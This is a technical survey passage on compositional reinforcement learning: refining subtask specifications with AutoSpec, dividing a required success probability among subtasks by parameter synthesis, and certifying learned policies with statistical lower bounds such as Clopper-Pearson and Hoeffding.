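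Language models can propose subtasks in words. *RDA* (2026), a system for designing rewards, prompts a model to split a task into about five measurable subtasks, or about ten for a long task, and to avoid numeric thresholds unless the task's own success condition contains them. This keeps the model from inventing numbers, but it leaves a phrase such as "move close to the cup" without a testable boundary. *Skill-Pro* (2026) keeps the start and stop conditions of a language model agent's skills entirely in natural language, so the entry set is whatever the model judges to fit the description.

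*ARM-FM* (2025) has a model turn a description in text and images into an automaton with rewards on its transitions. Given a labelling function, the formulas above would turn such an automaton into entry and goal sets. *StructRL* (2026) instead supplies exact tests by matching phrases to fixed conditions in a simulator. For example, "close the dishwasher" becomes a check that the door has passed a set threshold.

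One of its conditions shows why an exit test may not work as an entry condition. Once the simulator detects that the gripper holds an object, "grasped" stays true for good, even if the robot later drops the object. That is enough to record progress, but a policy for placing the object needs the object to be in the gripper at the start. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that any skill may stop because it succeeded, ran out of time or failed, so stopping doesn't establish that the skill had its intended effect.

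### AutoSpec: redrawing the conditions after a failure

Any of these sources can produce a wrong boundary. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that changes the abstract graph when learning fails. It works on top of an existing algorithm that learns a policy for each edge, and the user sets a success threshold.

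When the success rate of the policy for an edge $u \to u'$ is below the threshold, AutoSpec samples runs of that policy and tries four procedures for changing the edge, in a fixed order. After each attempt, it trains a policy for the changed edge, and it keeps the first change that raises the success rate above the threshold. It then relearns the policies for the new graph and moves on to the next edge.

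SeqRefine comes first and cuts two regions. It collects the states in the target region $b$ that the sampled runs reached and takes their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Only the part of $b$ inside the hull remains. It also takes the last $k$ states of each run that ended in an unsafe state and removes their hull from the edge's safe region $c$:

$$b_r = b \cap \mathrm{Hull}(\text{states reached in } b), \qquad c_r = c \setminus \mathrm{Hull}(\text{last } k \text{ states of unsafe runs}).$$

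AddRefine inserts a waypoint into an edge $u \to u'$. It takes the middle state of each successful run and makes the hull of these states within the safe region a new vertex $u''$. Two shorter edges, $u \to u''$ and $u'' \to u'$, replace the original edge.

PastRefine handles bad starting states by fitting a hyperplane that separates the starting states of successful runs from those of failed runs. The successful side becomes a new vertex $u^*$ with the same incoming edges as $u$, and the edge $u^* \to u'$ replaces $u \to u'$.

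If another vertex $u_i$ already has an edge to $u'$, OrRefine adds an edge $u \to u_i$ to create a detour through $u_i$. The first leg of the detour must stay within the safe region of the original edge $u \to u'$, and the second leg must stay within both that region and its own.

Ambadkar and colleagues introduce AutoSpec with a nine-room task in which the agent must reach a region called MID and then a region called GOAL. MID contains a trap, which the agent can enter but not leave. The formula is logically sound, since the agent can reach GOAL from the rest of MID, but the policy for the first edge is not trained to avoid the trap, because any state in MID counts as success. The policy for the second edge then fails whenever it starts in the trap. AutoSpec detects the problem by comparing the starting states of failed and successful runs, then removes the trap from MID.

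### Why the new specification implies the old one

Ambadkar and colleagues call a specification $\phi_r$ a refinement of $\phi$ if every run that satisfies $\phi_r$ also satisfies $\phi$. They compare the graphs before and after each procedure to prove that it produces a refinement.

SeqRefine only shrinks regions, so a run that reaches the smaller target within the smaller safe region also meets the original requirement. With AddRefine, a run from $u$ through $u''$ to $u'$ stays within the original safe region. With PastRefine, the run starts in a subset of the old region. With OrRefine, a run through $u_i$ starts in $\beta(u)$, ends in $\beta(u')$ and stays within the original edge's safe region, so it also completes the original edge.

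It follows that, for any policy, the probability of satisfying the original specification is at least the probability of satisfying the refined one, so a guarantee for the refined task carries over to the original. But refinement never raises the success rate of a fixed policy. Any gain has to come from training on a better target. The theorem also doesn't rule out bad cuts, because an empty target region would count as a refinement of anything.

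### What AutoSpec achieved

Ambadkar and colleagues first tested the procedures on nine-room tasks, each with a fault that matches one procedure. They trained policies with five random seeds and estimated each edge's success rate from 1,000 runs.

| Procedure | Fault in the task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target region | Part of the goal region is blocked | 15% | 85% |
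| SeqRefine, safe region | The shortest path uses a dangerous narrow passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | The route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | The goal is out of reach from some starting states | 40% | 80% |

In a fifth test, the direct route had a 0% success rate, and OrRefine added a route through another region. These tests show that each procedure can repair the fault it was designed for. They give little evidence of how often such faults occur or whether AutoSpec can handle several at once.

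In the test with the blocked goal room, Ambadkar and colleagues describe an agent that gets stuck in the trap part of the goal, but an agent inside the goal region has already succeeded. A more likely cause of the failures is that their experiment draws a goal position at random from the region for each run, so some runs require the agent to enter a room it can't enter. Cutting the region removes those runs.

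In a harder test, a building of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate on a formula with two either-or choices from near 0% to about 60% when it ran on top of DiRL, the learning algorithm of Jothimurugan and colleagues. It gave no improvement on top of LSTS, an algorithm that spreads training over all edges at once. Three regions had a success rate of 0%, so there were no successful runs from which to compute a hull or a waypoint.

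The most informative experiment randomised the doors and the positions of the regions. DiRL alone stalled at about 20%. With AutoSpec it reached about 60% in the main text and about 50% in the appendix. For 80% of the seeds, the main obstacle was a single edge out of a central region. AutoSpec improved that edge from 10–15% to 50–70%. Run time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds because AutoSpec trained four to seven extra edges per seed.

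These are large gains, but the rates are still far below the labyrinth's 0.95. Ambadkar and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99 to make improvements visible, and no success rate in the table reaches it. The published algorithm discards a change that leaves the edge below the threshold, so the experiments seem to have kept changes that the algorithm would reject.

### What a convex hull loses

The hull can be too small because it contains only places that the current policy reached, and that policy is assumed to be poor. If the policy always drifts to the left side of a doorway, ReachRefine (the part of SeqRefine that cuts the target) will remove the right side, even if the right side is a better place to start the next subtask. The loss is permanent because none of the four procedures enlarges a region.

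This problem grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Suppose the true region is a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, centred at the origin, and AutoSpec has $N$ sampled states in it. Every point $x$ in their convex hull is a weighted average of the samples $p_i$, so at least one sample satisfies $x \cdot p_i \geq |x|^2$. This means $x$ lies in the ball whose diameter is the line segment from the origin to $p_i$. That ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most $2^{-d}$ of the region, and the whole hull fills at most $N/2^d$. In three dimensions, the hull of a thousand samples can fill the region almost completely. In 25 dimensions, the size of the state in Jothimurugan and colleagues' robot arm task, it fills at most 0.003% of the region.

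A hull can also be too large, because it fills gaps. If the trap lies in the centre of MID and successful runs pass on all sides of it, the hull of the states they reached contains the trap, so the cut leaves the trap in MID. The same gap-filling can cause problems when AutoSpec cuts the safe region. If a corridor has lava along both walls, runs that end in the lava on the left and on the right produce a hull that spans the corridor, and removing it blocks the only way through. The refined specification would still imply the original, but no policy could satisfy it.

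Retraining the edge after each change detects a closed corridor, because the success rate drops to zero. Retraining doesn't detect damage to earlier edges, because the acceptance test covers only the edge being repaired.

### How a smaller entry set burdens the subtask before it

If shrinking a subtask's entry set leaves out some of the previous subtask's exit states, the two subtasks are no longer composable, and the designer has to shrink the exit set to match or give up the connection between them. In an abstract graph, the exit set shrinks automatically because the two sets are the same region.

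Suppose the first policy reaches MID with probability 0.95, and half of its arrivals are in a good part of MID, where the second policy has a 0.8 chance of success from every state. From the other half, the second policy always fails. Its average success rate is 0.4, so the whole task succeeds with probability $0.95 \times 0.4 = 0.38$. PastRefine then cuts MID down to the good part, which raises the second policy's success rate to 0.8. If the first policy isn't retrained and stops where it did before, it reaches the smaller region with probability only 0.475. The whole task still succeeds with probability $0.475 \times 0.8 = 0.38$, because the cut only moved failures from the second subtask to the first.

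The cut does raise the guarantee, though, without any further training. Before the cut, the worst entry state had a success probability of 0, so Theorem 1 gave a bound of 0 for the route. After the cut, the bound is 0.38. If the first policy then learns to reach the good part with probability 0.90, the bound rises to 0.72.

Every edge that leads into the region needs the same retraining. If one of them can't reach the smaller region reliably, its own entry set may have to shrink, and then the edge before it needs retraining too. This process ends at the first subtask, because the environment fixes its starting states. If the specification leaves out one of those states, the agent can still start there, and those runs are certain to fail.

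## How is the required probability divided among the subtasks?

After a designer fixes the entry sets, exit sets and time limits, each contract still needs a required probability. The labyrinth needs twelve of these probabilities, and infinitely many combinations would guarantee a probability of 0.95 for the whole task.

Researchers in formal verification call this kind of problem parameter synthesis. They look for values of the unknown probabilities in a parametric Markov decision process that make the process meet a specification. In *Synthesis in pMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2018) applied this to Ethernet, where two stations whose messages collide each wait for a random delay before trying again. They treated the delay probabilities as unknowns and found a distribution that gets the messages through faster, on average, than choosing all delays with equal probability.

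Neary and colleagues use parameter synthesis to look for the smallest required probabilities with which some high-level policy still meets the task specification.

### The program, line by line

The search is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are the required probabilities $p_c$ and $x(\tilde{s}, c)$, the expected number of times that the system starts subtask $c$ in high-level state $\tilde{s}$ during one run.

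$$\begin{aligned} \min_{x,\,p} \quad & \sum_{c} p_c && (1) \\ \text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}(\tilde{s})} x(\tilde{s}, c) = \delta_{\tilde{s}_I}(\tilde{s}) + \sum_{(\tilde{s}', c') \in \mathrm{pred}(\tilde{s})} x(\tilde{s}', c')\, p_{c'} && (2) \\ & x(\tilde{s}, c) \geq 0 && (3) \\ & 0 \leq p_c \leq 1 && (4) \\ & \sum_{(\tilde{s}', c') \in \mathrm{pred}(\tilde{s}_g)} x(\tilde{s}', c')\, p_{c'} \geq 1 - \delta && (5) \end{aligned}$$

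Here $\mathcal{C}(\tilde{s})$ is the set of subtasks available in $\tilde{s}$, and $\mathrm{pred}(\tilde{s})$ is the set of state-subtask pairs where completing the subtask from that state leads to $\tilde{s}$. The term $\delta_{\tilde{s}_I}(\tilde{s})$ is 1 for the start state and 0 for all others, while $\delta$ without a subscript is the allowed failure probability, which is 0.05 in the labyrinth.

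Line 1 adds up the requirements. Line 2 balances departures against arrivals at every state except the goal and the failure state. Its left side counts how often the system starts a subtask from $\tilde{s}$, and its right side counts how often the system gets there, either because the run begins there or because an earlier subtask succeeded. Failed attempts don't count as arrivals. Lines 3 and 4 keep the unknowns within sensible ranges. Line 5 requires the expected number of arrivals at the goal, which equals the probability of reaching it, to be at least $1 - \delta$.

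For a chain of four subtasks, line 2 gives $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = p_1$, $x_3 = p_1 p_2$ and $x_4 = p_1 p_2 p_3$. Line 5 then becomes $p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 \geq 0.95$, where the left side is the product from Theorem 1.

The high-level policy comes from the same solution:

$$\mu(\tilde{s}, c) = \frac{x(\tilde{s}, c)}{\sum_{c'} x(\tilde{s}, c')}.$$

If the system starts one subtask from $\tilde{s}$ on average 0.6 times per run and another 0.2 times, the policy chooses the first with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$.

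The program is *bilinear* because lines 2 and 5 multiply one unknown by another. If the $p_c$ are fixed, only the $x$ values are unknown, so the constraints become linear and the problem reduces to ordinary planning. The difficulty comes from choosing the route and the requirements at the same time.

### A four-room route against a five-room route

The average of several positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. For a single chain of four subtasks whose probabilities must have a product of 0.95, the average probability is therefore smallest when each is $0.95^{1/4} \approx 0.9873$.

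Suppose a second route leads to the same goal through five other rooms, each of which would need a success probability of 0.9898. The requirements sum to 3.95 for the four-room route and 4.95 for the five-room route, so the program picks the four-room route and sets the requirements of the other five rooms to 0. A high-level policy could also divide its runs between the routes, but this never helps. If the weighted average of two success probabilities is at least 0.95, one of them is already at least 0.95, and the system can drop the other route.

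A route with $n$ different subtasks has an objective value of $n(1-\delta)^{1/n}$, which rises by almost exactly 1 with each extra subtask. Before training starts, solving the program therefore amounts to finding the route with the fewest subtasks, however hard they are to learn.

The labyrinth's first plan, the four subtasks of the lava route, fits this. An equal split would require a probability of 0.987 for each subtask, but the required probability for the upper lava room after 600,000 training steps was 0.97. By then the program also kept each requirement at or above the success rate that the subtask's policy had already shown in tests. Two of the four rooms were at 1.00, which left the whole allowed failure probability to the other two. Splitting it equally between them gives $\sqrt{0.95} \approx 0.975$ each, consistent with the published 0.97.

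This route could not have met the 0.95 requirement under any division among its rooms. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so every room on a route must reach at least 0.95 by itself, and the success probability in the lava room stopped rising at 0.88.

### What the sum of requirements leaves out

Theorem 1 applies to any requirements that satisfy lines 2 to 5, so a poor objective increases training time but doesn't affect whether the guarantee is valid. Minimising the sum avoids training on subtasks that the plan doesn't use, because it gives them a requirement of 0. Any objective that rises with each $p_c$ would do the same.

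The sum of the subtasks' required probabilities is a poor measure of effort. Raising a requirement from 0.50 to 0.55 adds as much to the sum as raising one from 0.94 to 0.99, but the first change removes a tenth of the failures and the second removes five sixths. In the labyrinth, the upper lava room used up its budget of 500,000 training steps before the system abandoned that route, in a run of roughly 1.5 million steps. Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, and all ten runs met the specification by 1.4 million steps, so the detour through the lava rooms only delayed success.

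Once training is under way, Neary and colleagues replace the objective with $\sum_c (p_c - \hat{\sigma}_c)$, where $\hat{\sigma}_c$ is the estimated success rate of the current policy. The $\hat{\sigma}_c$ are constants when the solver runs, so subtracting them does not change which $p_c$ minimize the objective, even though the new sum looks like a measure of the remaining work. What the system has learned about difficulty affects the solution only through limits on the $p_c$, such as the floors above.

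Giving each subtask a weight $w_c$ for its difficulty and minimising $\sum_c w_c p_c$ can require the easier subtasks to succeed with probability 1, even when the difficulties differ by only about 5%. Take a chain of four subtasks with a required probability of 0.95, and give three of them a weight of 1. If the fourth has a weight above $1/0.95 \approx 1.053$, the minimum sets $p_c$ to exactly 1 for the first three and 0.95 for the fourth.

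The cost of a subtask's requirement $p_c$ has to grow without limit as $p_c$ approaches 1. Let $\varepsilon_c = 1 - p_c$ be the subtask's allowed failure rate. One candidate for the cost is $w_c / \varepsilon_c$, which matches the way the number of test runs grows as the allowed failure rate shrinks. Another is $w_c \log(1/\varepsilon_c)$, which grows more slowly, rising by the same amount each time the allowed failure rate halves. If the allowed failure rates are small and add up to $\delta$, the total cost is lowest when $\varepsilon_c$ is proportional to $\sqrt{w_c}$ under the first cost and to $w_c$ under the second.

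The table compares them for a chain of four rooms with a total allowance of 5%, where one room is four times as hard as the others.

| Cost of a requirement | Allowance for the hard room | Allowance for each easy room |
|---|---|---|
| $p_c$ | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| $w_c p_c$ | 5% | 0 |
| $w_c \log(1/\varepsilon_c)$ | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| $w_c / \varepsilon_c$ | 2% | 1% |

The choice of objective can also change the route. Under $w_c/\varepsilon_c$, the minimum total for a route is $(\sum_c \sqrt{w_c})^2 / \delta$. A route of five easy rooms, each with weight 1, has a total of $25/\delta$. A route of three easy rooms and one hard room of weight $w$ has a total of $(3 + \sqrt{w})^2/\delta$, which is larger when $w$ exceeds 4. With this objective and a sensible weight on the lava room, the labyrinth's system could have taken the longer route from the start.

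A sensible weight is hard to choose in advance because nobody knows how hard a room is to learn until a learner has tried it, and a guess based on how the room looks may be wrong.

### Risk allocation in path planning

Vehicle planning has involved a similar division for years. A *chance constraint* requires a vehicle to avoid every obstacle over a whole trip with at least a stated probability. A common method splits the allowed failure probability among the time steps and adds up the shares, as in the quick estimate for chains of subtasks. Equal shares are wasteful because a vehicle doesn't need the share for a time step when it is far from any obstacle.

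Iterative risk allocation, which Ono and Williams introduced in 2008, first divides the allowed risk equally among the steps and plans a path. It then moves risk allowance from the steps that didn't need it to those where the safety margin constrains the path, and plans again. The labyrinth's floors had much the same effect when two rooms reached 1.00 and the lava room's requirement fell from 0.987 to about 0.975.

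The vehicle planner, however, can use its model of the noise to calculate how much shorter the path becomes if one step gets a larger allowance. For a learned policy, the corresponding quantity is how much training a looser requirement saves, and no formula gives it in advance.

### When one policy serves two rooms

In Neary and colleagues' model, a plan can't use the same subtask twice. Each subtask leads to a single high-level state, and a plan that chooses subtasks based only on the current state would make the same choice there again and loop. But two subtasks can share a policy, for example when a route passes through two identical rooms.

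Suppose a chain of four subtasks uses one policy twice and two other policies once each. If the shared policy must succeed with probability $p_1$ and the others with probabilities $p_2$ and $p_3$, the constraint is $p_1^2 p_2 p_3 \geq 0.95$. If the objective counts each policy once, the minimum of $p_1 + p_2 + p_3$ is at $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = p_3 = 0.975$. Testing cannot verify this contract, because no finite number of successful runs shows that a policy never fails. If the objective counts the shared policy once per use, as $2p_1 + p_2 + p_3$, all three requirements return to 0.9873.

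Counting per use is a workaround, because a designer trains and tests a shared policy only once. The term $1/\varepsilon_c$ works without it. Counted once per policy, this term gives the shared policy a requirement of 0.990 and the other two 0.985. The shared policy's contract is stricter because each of its failures affects the task in two places, but tests can still confirm it.

Reusing policies across tasks is simpler. The second rearranged labyrinth uses two old policies and one new one, so dividing the required 0.95 equally would mean each must succeed with probability 0.983. If the two old policies had already reached 0.99 in tests (an illustrative figure), the new one would need only $0.95/0.99^2 \approx 0.969$.

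### How solvers deal with a product of two unknowns

Neary and colleagues pass the program to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, which finds a solution that is optimal over the whole range of possible values. The standard way to do this is to replace each product $x \cdot p$ with a new variable $w$. If $x$ and $p$ both lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\max(0,\; x + p - 1) \;\leq\; w \;\leq\; \min(x, p).$$

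These limits are linear, so the solver can quickly find the best solution of the loosened problem, which is at least as good as any solution of the real one. If $w$ differs from $x \cdot p$ in that solution, the solver halves the range of $x$ or $p$ and solves the loosened problem again on each half, where the limits are tighter. The largest possible error in a product is a quarter of the area of the box formed by the ranges of $x$ and $p$, so the first cut reduces it from 0.25 to 0.125. The solver discards any box whose loosened optimum is worse than a real solution it has already found.

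The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of products, but the labyrinth has only twelve subtasks. The system solves the program once every 50,000 training steps, or about thirty times in a run. The whole run, including training, took 25 minutes on a laptop.

Larger models need approximations. The 2018 method of Cubuktepe and colleagues works from a current guess $(\hat{y}, \hat{z})$ and splits each product into two parts:

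$$2yz = (y + z)^2 - (y^2 + z^2).$$

The first part is convex (bowl-shaped), which solvers handle well, but the minus sign makes the second part difficult. The method replaces $y^2 + z^2$ with its tangent at the guess. A tangent to a bowl lies below it, so the replacement overstates $yz$ by $\tfrac{1}{2}\big((y - \hat{y})^2 + (z - \hat{z})^2\big)$. This is safe in their problem, which is to keep the probability of a bad event below a limit, because any solution of the approximate problem also solves the real one. If the approximate problem has no solution yet, the method allows violations with a penalty, uses the result as the next guess and repeats.

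After each round, a program called a model checker calculates the exact probability for the current parameter values and tests whether they already meet the specification. This check made the method at least sixty times faster on a maze benchmark. The largest model the method solved had 2,420 unknown parameters, and it ran out of memory on one with 4,545.

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs*, replaced the whole product with a linear approximation. This is faster, but the approximation can err in either direction, so its solution may fail the real specification. They therefore limit how far the solver can move from the current guess and have the model checker evaluate each result. If the probability improves, they accept the new values; otherwise they reduce the limit and try again.

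The table gives some of their running times, with a limit of 20 minutes. In the drone and satellite models, the unknowns are the probabilities with which a controller chooses its moves.

| Model | States | Parameters | Linear approximation | Gurobi on the exact problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message retransmission | 20,999 | 2 | 6 s | 5 s |
| Maze | 1,303 | 590 | 1 s | no solution in time |
| Drone avoiding an intruder | 4,179 | 1,053 | 3 s | no solution in time |
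| Satellite avoiding collisions | 217,561 | 10,042 | 370 s | no solution in time |

Gurobi's own search finished only on the models with two parameters. That doesn't rule out using it on a labyrinth with about a dozen high-level states, but it suggests that the approach won't scale to thousands of subtasks. The runs used version 9.0, and later versions may do better.

Because of the approximations, the search may settle on a local optimum, and its failure to find a solution doesn't prove that none exists. For one of the satellite models, the 2021 method took 14 seconds to find a controller with a success probability of 0.9 but found none with 0.95 in 20 minutes, so it is unclear whether one exists.

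### Splitting the parameter space into regions

Region methods can show that no suitable values exist. They bound the success probability over a whole box of parameter values and split the box if the bounds are inconclusive. Quatmann and colleagues developed one of these methods, and Junges and colleagues cover the approach in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019).

Cubuktepe and colleagues give a small example of a chain of three steps that succeed with probabilities $v$, $1 - v$ and $v$. Suppose that the specification allows the chain to reach its end with probability at most 0.2, and that the region to check is $v$ between 0.4 and 0.6. For the check, $v$ is allowed to take a different value at each step. The highest possible product is then $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.216$, which is above the limit, so the region is undecided. Splitting the region at 0.5 lowers the highest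 product to $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ in the lower half and $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ in the upper half. Both are below 0.2, so every value of $v$ in the original region meets the specification.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of parameters, so the method suits models with only a few unknowns.

### Why the labyrinth is an easy case

Parameter synthesis is very hard in general. The *existential theory of the reals* (ETR) is the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Its hardest problems, called ETR-complete, are at least as hard as any in NP. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that deciding whether some parameter values make the probability of reaching a target at least (or at most) a given threshold is ETR-complete,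 even when the model contains no choices between actions. With a fixed number of parameters, it takes only polynomial time. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, lists the loop-free version as ETR-complete as well.

The hard cases require a parameter whose increase helps some steps and hurts others. In the three-step chain, for example, raising $v$ helps two steps and hurts the third. Neary and colleagues' model has no such parameter. Raising any $p_c$ can never lower the probability of reaching the goal, because a success always moves the system along its route and a failure always ends the run.

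This lets us quickly test whether any division exists by setting every $p_c$ to its highest allowed value and solving the resulting Markov decision process with standard methods. The highest allowed value is 1 for a subtask that still has training budget and the tested success rate for one whose budget has run out. If the resulting probability of reaching the goal is below 0.95, no choice of requirements will work.

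A short program can also find the best division. For fixed requirements, at least one optimal high-level policy makes no random choices, so it follows a single route. Every subtask on that route that isn't held at its floor or ceiling gets the same required probability, so that probability is the only unknown. The program can list the routes, find the probability for each one, and keep the route that needs the smallest total rise above the floors. This is trivial for the labyrinth and still feasible for a 10-by-10 grid of rooms, which has 48,620 corner-to-corner routes that only go right or down. The number of routes grows rapidly with the size of the grid, however.

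Gurobi is more useful when the designer adds conditions that the shortcut can't handle, such as a limit on the expected number of steps in a run. Since $x(\tilde{s}, c)$ counts the expected starts of each subtask, $\sum x(\tilde{s}, c)\, T_c$ is an upper bound on that number, and the designer can cap it with one more linear constraint. The best policy may then have to choose between routes at random.

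The shortcut also depends on every failure ending the run. If a failed subtask sent the agent to a rescue route more reliable than the planned one, raising that subtask's $p_c$ would lower the model's probability of success. The bound in Theorem 1 could fail for the same reason, because a policy that did better than its contract could make the whole system do worse.

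## How is a learned policy tested against its required probability?

A required probability of 0.99 applies to a policy's true success probability, which testers can only estimate from a finite number of runs. Neary and colleagues run each policy 300 times, from entry states drawn uniformly at random, and use the raw success rate in the high-level model. Klukas and Neary use 128 runs per policy and note that these success rates are not certified lower bounds.

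Raw rates are good enough for deciding which policy to train next, where a mistake wastes only some training time. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough and defend them for that purpose. Raw rates are weak evidence that a contract holds. In about 15% of 300-run tests, a policy with a true success probability of 0.98 succeeds at least 297 times, a rate of 0.99 or better. A chain of five such policies succeeds with probability 0.90. Conversely, a policy that succeeds with probability exactly 0.99 has a lower observed rate in about 35% of tests.

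### From a count to a lower bound

A lower confidence bound is a number calculated from test runs that lies below the true success probability with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of bounds calculated this way are too high.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, use two standard bounds of this kind. Suppose that $s$ of $m$ runs succeed, so the estimated success rate is $\hat{p} = s/m$, and let $\beta$ be the allowed error probability, such as 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives the lower bound

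$$\hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2m}}.$$

The exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the value $L$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=s}^{m} \binom{m}{i} L^i (1-L)^{m-i} = \beta.$$

The sum is the chance of seeing at least $s$ successes if the true success probability is $L$. A policy with a lower success probability would therefore succeed that often less than 5% of the time. If every run succeeds, the equation reduces to $L^m = \beta$, so $L = \beta^{1/m}$.

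For 300 runs at 95% confidence, the bounds are:

| Failures in 300 runs | Raw rate | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.926 | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.974 |

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each outcome lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for outcomes that vary as much as fair coin flips. The outcomes of a policy that nearly always succeeds vary much less, and the exact bound takes this into account. Certifying a required probability of 0.99 takes 299 runs without a failure using the exact bound, and 14,979 using Hoeffding's inequality.

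Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for quantities that aren't yes-or-no, such as the time a run takes, but it can be very loose for those too. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) present *CORE-RL*, a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the vendor keeps secret. They measured an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs of one policy, but the Hoeffding lower bound was −273.54, because the bound depends on the range of rewards possible in principle. For such quantities, Schnitzer and colleagues use a bound that adapts to the measured spread.

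The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is instead too narrow. After 300 successes in 300 runs, it has zero width and gives a success probability of exactly 1.

### How much better than its requirement a policy has to be

A policy that only just meets its contract will almost certainly fail a strict test. If the contract requires a success probability of 0.99 and the test allows no failures in 299 runs, a policy with a true success probability of 0.99 passes about 5% of the time. Even a policy at 0.995, which fails half as often as the contract allows, passes only 22% of the time.

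With more runs, a policy that exceeds the required probability is more likely to pass. A tester can allow one failure in 473 runs, or three in 773, and still certify a success probability of at least 0.99 at 95% confidence. The policy with a true success probability of 0.995 passes the 773-run test 46% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of runs and the allowed failures before starting.

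Extra confidence takes far fewer additional runs than a stricter requirement. Reducing the error probability from 5% to 1% raises the number of runs from 299 to 459, but raising the requirement from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about ten times as many runs.

### Independent runs of a frozen policy

Both bounds assume that the runs are independent and have the same success probability. GS and colleagues meet these conditions by freezing the policy, drawing a new initial state and new noise for every run, and resetting the simulator between runs. In the building whose floor is wet one day in ten, 300 runs on a single dry day would break the assumption and provide no evidence about performance on wet floors.

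The tested policy must also be the one the system will run. During training, Klukas and Neary's agents explore by choosing a random action 20% of the time. The 128 test runs omit these random actions, so the measured success rate applies only to a team that also runs without them. If all 128 runs succeed, the exact lower bound on the success probability is 0.977.

Every bound holds for the distribution from which the tester drew the entry states, but it does not establish whether a uniform distribution is the right choice.

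### The cost of certifying a chain of five

Suppose a chain of five subtasks must succeed with probability 0.95, the tester wants 95% confidence, and no run fails. The number of runs needed depends on what the tester wants to claim.

The most demanding claim is that all five lower bounds are correct at once. A tester can keep the chance that at least one bound is wrong to at most 5% by allowing each bound a 1% error probability, since this chance is at most the sum of the five. Showing a success probability of $0.95^{1/5} \approx 0.9898$ at that error probability then takes 449 runs for each subtask.

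The split isn't necessary if the designer fixes the five requirements in advance and accepts the chain only if every subtask passes. A bad chain has at least one subtask that breaks its contract, and that subtask passes its test at most 5% of the time. Every subtask can therefore use the full 5%, which reduces the number of trials per subtask to 293.

A joint test makes a claim only about the product. If each subtask runs $m$ times, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

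$$p_1^m \, p_2^m \, p_3^m \, p_4^m \, p_5^m = (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5)^m.$$

If the product of the subtasks' success probabilities is below 0.95, the chance that every subtask succeeds in all $m$ of its independent test runs is below $0.95^m$. Since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, 59 runs of each subtask without a failure certify with 95% confidence that the product is at least 0.95, regardless of the number of subtasks.

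| Test | Runs per subtask | Subtask runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Five lower bounds, error probability split | 449 | 2,245 |
| Five fixed requirements, all must pass | 293 | 1,465 |
| Joint test of the product | 59 | 295 |
| Running the whole task 59 times | 59 | 295 |

Testing the whole task requires the same number of subtask runs as the joint test because each successful run uses every subtask once. Klukas and Neary ran 50 final tests of each trained team in three benchmark games and report a success rate of 100%. For a single team, 50 successes in 50 runs give a lower bound of 0.942 on the success probability, and nine more successful runs would have raised the bound to 0.95.

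Bounds get looser as the error probability is split among more estimates. Schnitzer and colleagues compared their method, which works directly from the outcomes of complete runs, with an earlier one that estimates every transition probability in a model and divides the error probability among those estimates. Their method gave tighter bounds with the same data, and the gap was wider in a larger grid world.

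### What separate tests gain

If a joint test of the subtasks needs at least as many runs as a test of the whole task, testing subtasks separately doesn't save runs on a single task. Its advantages are parallel work and reuse.

Five testers can each test a different room at the same time, without the complete labyrinth. A failure in one room doesn't interrupt the other tests, whereas a failed run of the whole task gives no information about the rooms after the one where it failed.

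Reusing test counts saves runs when part of the system changes. If the designer replaces one of the five policies, the new policy needs 59 runs and the counts for the other four remain valid. The counts for old policies also remain valid in the rearranged labyrinths.

For this kind of reuse, testers should keep the raw counts as well as the bounds, so that they can repeat the joint calculation for a new chain. A joint test with 59 successful runs of each subtask implies only that any one subtask succeeds with probability at least 0.95, and five such bounds multiply to only 0.77. If the counts differ and no run failed, the smallest count determines the joint bound. The 2,245 runs of the largest test, analysed jointly, would certify the chain at 0.993 instead of 0.95.

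### Testing until the policy passes

These numbers all assume one planned test. Neary and colleagues' algorithm instead tests a policy after every 50,000 training steps, up to ten times before its training budget runs out. Suppose a policy has stopped improving at a true success probability of 0.98, but its contract requires 0.99. Its raw success rate reaches 0.99 in about 15% of tests, so it has about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests.

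An exact lower bound makes it less likely that repeated testing will accept a policy that falls short of its requirement, but doesn't rule it out. If each test has a 5% error probability, a policy just below its requirement can pass at least one of ten tests with a probability of up to 40%.

The algorithm's estimates are also biased upward, because it selects the policy with the largest shortfall for more training and re-tests only that policy. A policy that was lucky in its test appears to have no shortfall, so its estimate stays in the model, while an unlucky policy gets another test. The algorithm stops as soon as the model, using these same estimates, predicts a success probability above 0.95. In the labyrinth, the separately measured success rate of the whole system stayed close to the prediction, so the bias did no visible harm there. It would matter more with fewer runs per test or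 more subtasks.

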